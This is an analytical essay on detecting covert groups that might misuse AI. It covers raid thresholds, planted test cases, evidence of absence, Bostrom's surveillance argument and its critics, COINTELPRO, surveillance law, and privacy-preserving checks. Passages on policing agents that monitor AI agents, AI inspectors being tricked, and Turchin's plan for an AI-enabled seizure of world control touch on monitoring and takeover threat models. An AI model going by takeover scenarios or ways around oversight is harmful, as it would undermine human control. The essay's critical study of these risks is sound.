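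Checking the records again is nearly always better than a raid unless an attack is about to happen, because another check would clear most of the innocent groups with little harm. A simple calculation that compares a raid only with doing nothing ignores this option, and would allow much harsher action on much weaker evidence. If stopping a dangerous group prevents harm B and wrongly raiding an innocent one causes harm C, a raid is better than doing nothing whenever the chance that the group is dangerous exceeds C / (B + C). If B is 99 times C, as it easily could be for a group that might kill thousands, this threshold is 1%. Police could then raid all 1,000 innocent groups in the example to stop ten dangerous ones.

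The steps don't always have to follow this order. News of a planned police search prompted Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway, so asking questions can be dangerous if a group may already have a weapon. In that case it is better to go straight to a judge. A company can also cut off access too early, as OpenAI did when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker without telling the police. In a serious case, the company should save its records and contact the police before closing the account.

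Each case being monitored needs a date by which someone either closes it or explains what new evidence justifies continuing. That review should come earlier if the group is expected to be ready soon.

If the suspects control the authority that would usually act, as a faction in a ministry might, a different authority is needed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments verifying AI agreements require several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would also make it harder for one faction to misuse the system. Inspectors need the host government's agreement to enter a site in another country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) leaves open what a proportionate response to a violation would be.

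### Testing a detection system

Real covert groups are too rare to show whether a detection system works, so testers have to use planted exercises. Officials who know about the test invent a group and leave traces it might produce, such as a suspicious server order, a set of linked accounts and a call from a worried relative. They then measure how many traces anyone notices, how long someone takes to connect them, and whether the case reaches a person with the authority to act, the stage where much of the 2001 failure occurred.

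If a system finds all 20 groups planted to test it, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The result also applies only to groups like the planted ones. A red team, whose job is to think like an adversary, can help by designing cases that the system's builders didn't expect. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe still need to go through such tests.

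Planted cases may also keep human reviewers alert. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. The students found more of the rare real targets when the researchers mixed in extra targets and pointed them out afterwards. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where a program adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

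When the students had to look for either of two letters, planting letters mainly helped them find the one that the researchers had planted more often. An agency whose planted cases always involve a doomsday sect may therefore train its staff to overlook a clique of officials. Planted cases may also be no better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding them to breast scans didn't catch more cancers than having two people read each scan.

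Analysts can test detection software without examining real people's records. The National Research Council recommended adding invented terrorists to a synthetic population and checking whether the program finds them. At a minimum, a program should also be able to find the September 11 hijackers from their historical records. If it passes, an agency should try it at a few sites first and test it again as conditions change.

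Finding missed cases is harder. In the example, the three-sign rule misses two groups out of a million, so a random check of 10,000 unflagged groups would have only about a 2% chance of including either. Reviewers have to start from groups exposed by other means, such as an attack, a defector or an unrelated arrest, and check the records to see which signs were there and who had them. They also need to count how many harmless groups had the same signs at the time. Otherwise they may recommend a rule that would have caught the last group but would flag thousands of innocent ones. One safeguard is to mix the missed group's file with files on harmless groups and ask analysts who don't know the outcome to pick out the dangerous one.

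### When nothing turns up

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only if it would probably have found something. If investigators think there is a probability q that a dangerous group is active, and their search would detect such a group with probability d, then after an unsuccessful search the probability falls to:

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Suppose q is 20%. If the search would have detected the group half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 11%. If it would have detected the group only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 18%. For a small group running a downloaded model on its own servers, the chance of detection may be even lower than one in ten.

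Several searches that find nothing may be little more reassuring than one. Customer records, satellite images and surveys of large data centres would all miss the same small group, so finding nothing in all three doesn't provide three independent pieces of evidence that no group exists. Investigators should also check that each search was carried out, because evidence can be collected and left untested, as the samples from Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax release were.

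## Keeping the search within limits

A small group with a downloaded model and two servers could escape detection unless investigators got a lucky tip. That makes it tempting to widen the search until it covers everyone. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for being able to watch everyone, though it also gives serious reasons for caution.

### The argument for watching everyone

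Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

He asks what would have happened if the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom regards that as luck. His argument then runs as follows:

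1. Some future technology may let a few people devastate civilisation. By this he means killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". The threat of punishment won't stop them.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent people from inventing such a technology, or change human motives so completely that no one is willing to use it.
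4. Governments would therefore have to catch every attempt in advance, which requires extremely effective preventive policing.
5. A single country that refused to do this could doom the rest, so some global authority would have to make every country comply.

The technology could be dangerous even if it took several people to use it. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five semi-skilled people work for a year and release a germ that kills billions. If the same effort produced only one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive.

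The third step includes an estimate that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. The estimate is this low because nobody knows how many willing people a given technology would require. Suppose the number required could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. The chance of that is log₁₀(2)/6, or about 5%.

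To illustrate the fourth step, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

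Such a system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on.

He also worries that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority control private life, and make everyone more guarded. If a bad ideology took over a world government, there might be no other country left to show a better way. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and doesn't judge whether total surveillance would be good overall. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

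### Whether the premise is true

The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive and has yet to see a data series that shows it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked for a trend in the damage done by small actors and found no strong one. Sandberg calculated that an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need big support teams.

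This is a good answer to anyone who says the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who is concerned with an invention that may not follow any trend. A chart of bombs up to 1944 wouldn't have predicted Hiroshima. Also, AI agents may replace support teams. METR's time horizon is a data series that is rising fast, but it measures work on computers rather than deaths, so it doesn't meet Hanson's demand.

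Hanson also warns that extreme cases make bad law. Anyone who counts an unlikely catastrophe as a reason for more government should also count the unlikely catastrophes that more government could cause.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor itself. He argues that inventions build on one another, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous ones and avoid them. He points out that a mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part of the car. Mapping seems practical for some research on pathogens, where the danger is visible beforehand. But a good map would also help a covert group decide where to look, and it comes too late for open-weight models already in circulation.

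Second, Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation, and that expanded surveillance could radicalise more. This is only a hypothesis, because his main illustration is a novel. In Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, Red Guards beat Ye Wenjie's father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Bostrom's arithmetic also applies to increases. If one person might be enough to destroy civilisation, doubling the number of willing people adds little to the risk. For smaller attacks, though, it could mean twice as many attempts.

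### The danger from the watchers

Bryan Caplan, another economist, argues in his chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that better surveillance alone is unlikely to make a totalitarian regime last longer. Stalin and Mao already ruled until death without it. Their systems softened because their successors lost faith, partly after seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan therefore fears world government most, since it would leave no freer country for comparison.

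Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more. He raised the estimate to 25% if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1% if the number didn't fall at all. He admits these are guesses, but they imply that Bostrom's fifth step is far more dangerous than his fourth.

Caplan thought cameras would do little to expose secret doubters inside the ruling party, but an AI model that reads every official's messages might find many of them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and how an international market spreads the technology beyond dictatorships. Surveillance with fewer staff also leaves fewer people who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

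Bostrom replies that if a government builds a careful system in calm times, it might avoid building a harsher one in a panic. That's possible, but the careful system would have to stay careful under every later government. Bostrom himself quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be "difficult to dismantle".

A clique that wanted power would also want to control a system that watches everyone, because the system would record where opponents live, whom they trust and what they are planning. It would cover the investigators too. The insiders who already run it would be best placed to seize it, as with AI-enabled coups. Italy's P2 lodge, for example, had the heads of the intelligence services on its membership list. Total surveillance might therefore reduce the danger from sects and terrorists while increasing the danger from officials.

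Monitoring AI systems instead of people avoids only part of this problem. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But when an agent handles someone's letters and accounts, monitoring the agent also means monitoring that person. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) considers "policing agents", AI systems that would monitor other AI agents and intervene when their behaviour crossed a risk threshold. It warns that policing agents could become a new form of surveillance that is open to abuse.

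Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks, has outlined a plan in which the remedy looks much like the danger. The secret service of a nuclear superpower would use specialised AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country. It would take control of the world, set up a global "AI police", and either ban advanced AI research or let it advance slowly along a safe path. Turchin says he isn't recommending this plan and that it could be dangerous and immoral, but he thinks it could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

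A secretive organisation would thus impose a drastic act on everyone else to save them. Apart from its size and government budget, it would closely resemble the would-be rescuers that a detection system is supposed to find. Turchin himself recognises two of the main dangers, that the service might overestimate its lead and start a world war, and that corrupt officials might use the system for their own ends.

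### What the law allows

Existing law leaves room for targeted investigation but makes it hard to search everyone.

In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a US appeals court held that a city carries out a search when it records a home's electricity use every 15 minutes, because the data can reveal what people do indoors. The court allowed the programme because the city was managing its grid, but said it might rule differently if police could easily get the data. In 2025 a California court ruled against the Sacramento utility's practice of giving police bulk lists of heavy users, because searching whole postcodes for possible crimes was not an investigation of a particular crime.

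Businesses have less protection from searches. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), American safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but they can get one without evidence of wrongdoing by showing that they chose the site under a neutral plan. Random inspections for hidden chips could probably work the same way if Congress authorised them.

In the European Union, a household's meter readings are personal data, so police need a legal basis to use them, and their use must be necessary and proportionate. The closest guide to automated searches is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a ruling by the EU's highest court on screening airline passengers' booking records. The court upheld the system but restricted it to terrorism and serious crime, required a person to review each match, and ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria. It also barred governments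 from keeping records for more than six months on passengers who show no sign of risk. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) points out that passengers are generally unaware of this screening, and that it is vulnerable to "function creep", the gradual spread of surveillance to new purposes.

American AI companies can generally screen private conversations on their own services if their terms say so. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets providers of communication services disclose messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, while the government normally needs a warrant to demand them. It isn't clear how far the Act covers chatbots. If the government ordered companies to search every conversation, the companies might count as government agents, and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches would then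 apply.

European data protection law requires a company to have a legal ground for screening. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose a general monitoring duty on online intermediaries, but requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. A company that reports one alarming user is therefore in a much stronger legal position than a government that wants every user searched, although the Act's application to chatbots is uncertain.

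**Infiltrating lawful movements.** The US Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that the Constitution doesn't protect people who unknowingly confide in an informer, so police need no warrant to use one. The Justice Department's 2008 guidelines forbid the FBI to investigate Americans solely to monitor lawful speech or protest. But they let the FBI use informers in an early stage called an assessment, before it has evidence of a crime.

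In Europe, infiltration has to respect the rights to private life and free association. In 2021 a British tribunal found that police had violated the rights of Kate Wilson, an environmental campaigner whom an undercover officer had deceived into a relationship. Infiltration can also ruin a case. In 2003 Germany's constitutional court stopped an attempt to ban the far-right NPD because state informers had held posts in the party's leadership, and it was unclear which of the party's statements and actions were its own.

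### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme called COINTELPRO against American political movements. It began with the Communist Party and spread to the Ku Klux Klan, civil rights leaders, Black nationalists and opponents of the Vietnam War. Besides watching their targets, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and tried to get people dismissed from their jobs. They also sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

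Officials justified the programme as a way to prevent violence and protect national security. Some of its targets, such as the Klan, were violent, but others were not. The FBI used about 1,300 informers against the small Socialist Workers Party between 1960 and 1976. In *Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General* (1986), a federal judge found no evidence that any of them had ever reported planned or actual violence, terrorism or espionage. After a few years, the lack of such reports should have counted strongly in the party's favour, but the FBI continued to investigate it.

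A few anti-war activists, rather than any overseer, exposed COINTELPRO. In March 1971 they broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers. A Senate inquiry led by Frank Church documented the abuses in the mid-1970s, and Congress then created permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies.

The FBI had chosen most of these targets for their politics, and nobody outside the bureau had to approve the work or decide when it should end. An agency that searches for covert groups today could make the same mistakes with campaigners against AI, and it would have software that reads far more than 1,300 informers could.

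### Narrower ways to watch

A government can keep much of the benefit of a search while collecting far less about innocent people. The table's second and third columns are judgements about how each limit would work against covert groups.

| Limit | What it helps to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch chips and dangerous materials, not people | Files on lawful beliefs and friendships | The group needs nothing unusual |
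| Use automated checks that reveal only violations | Staff browsing through private records | Those in charge redefine a violation |
| Require warrants | Searches based on rumour or dislike | The judge hears only the investigators' side |
| Have outsiders audit the watchers | Secret misuse | The auditors depend on the people they audit |
| Set time limits | Monitoring that outlives its reason | Renewal becomes routine |
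| Make powerful projects disclose what they do | A hidden lead for a few insiders | Groups that nobody knows about disclose nothing |

Bostrom recommends starting with limited measures like the first. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so customers wouldn't need their own DNA synthesis machines. Governments could also track key laboratory equipment and check the backgrounds of people who do certain experiments. These measures would affect thousands of specialists, while the panopticon would affect everyone.

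Automated checks rest on structured transparency, which means arranging a flow of information so that each person learns only what they need. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides it into five parts and compares them to sending a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, and output privacy means leaving sensitive personal details out of the letter. Input verification is the signature. Output verification is a wax seal, which proves that nobody has altered the contents. Flow governance is a safe that only the recipient can open.

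A search of electricity records for hidden computing sites could use all five protections. The utility would run an agreed program on its own computers, so inspectors would never see the readings (input privacy). The program would output only the addresses of premises with a large, steady load, with no details of anyone's daily routine (output privacy). Meters would sign their readings to prove where they came from (input verification). A digital seal would show that the utility had run the agreed program and hadn't changed the result (output verification). The list could be opened only if the utility, a regulator and a judge all consented (flow governance).

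*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) adds that such tools let small actors audit information they can't see. A civil liberties group could confirm that the program had searched only for what the rules allowed, without reading anyone's data.

Scher proposes something similar for AI companies under an international agreement. An AI would read a company's code and report only violations, such as a forbidden training method. Inspectors wouldn't learn the company's other secrets, but they would need proof that the check ran every time and that nobody had tricked or corrupted the AI.

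These techniques control who sees the results of a search, but they don't make the search legitimate. If all the keyholders agreed, the same kind of system could identify everyone who had attended a protest while protecting everyone else's privacy. Scher warns that verification methods could serve political repression if governments adopt them without safeguards. He considers whistleblower schemes among the least open to such misuse.

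The keyholders therefore need to be independent of each other, and the auditors need to see what the watchers searched for as well as what they found. Time limits also need care because they can be renewed repeatedly, as Japan has done with its surveillance of Aum Shinrikyo's successors. Those renewals may have been justified, but a time limit is a stronger check if the agency has to show what the monitoring has found since the last renewal.

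### Opening up powerful projects

The public can also watch the people most able to seize power. In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom mentions an extreme version of this, in which an AI laboratory installs always-on webcams and microphones so that anyone can follow its research conversations and management meetings.

He separates several kinds of openness because their effects differ. If a project is open about its goals, plans and governance, outsiders can supervise it, and rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to cut corners on safety. Openness about what its models can do gives society more time to prepare. It also lets the government know when it would have to step in to take control, which is reassuring only if the government is more trustworthy than the company.

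Openness about code and scientific methods has a bigger downside, because it brings competitors closer together. A developer that has finished a very advanced AI might need six more months to make it safe. It can wait if it has a long lead, but in a close race, waiting may let a less careful developer win.

Sharing methods makes it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, but it can also improve a small group's chance of being first to build a very powerful system if the last step is a single clever idea. Bostrom suggests that a team's chances would grow roughly in proportion to its size when everyone shares their work, and faster than that when each team has to discover everything itself. With shared work, a team of 10 would therefore have about one hundredth of the chance of a team of 1,000. Without it, the smaller team would have one ten-thousandth of the chance if chances grew with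 the square of team size.

It is probably best to publish goals, capabilities, safety methods and the rules for who may use a model, but keep dangerous technical details private. That would help against a faction inside a known company or ministry, but it wouldn't reveal a sect with its own servers.

Voluntary openness is also weak because, as Bostrom points out, a project could share its work in the early years and stop as the decisive stage approached. A faction planning to take power would have strong reason to do that, so disclosure has to be a duty that the project's leaders can't cancel.
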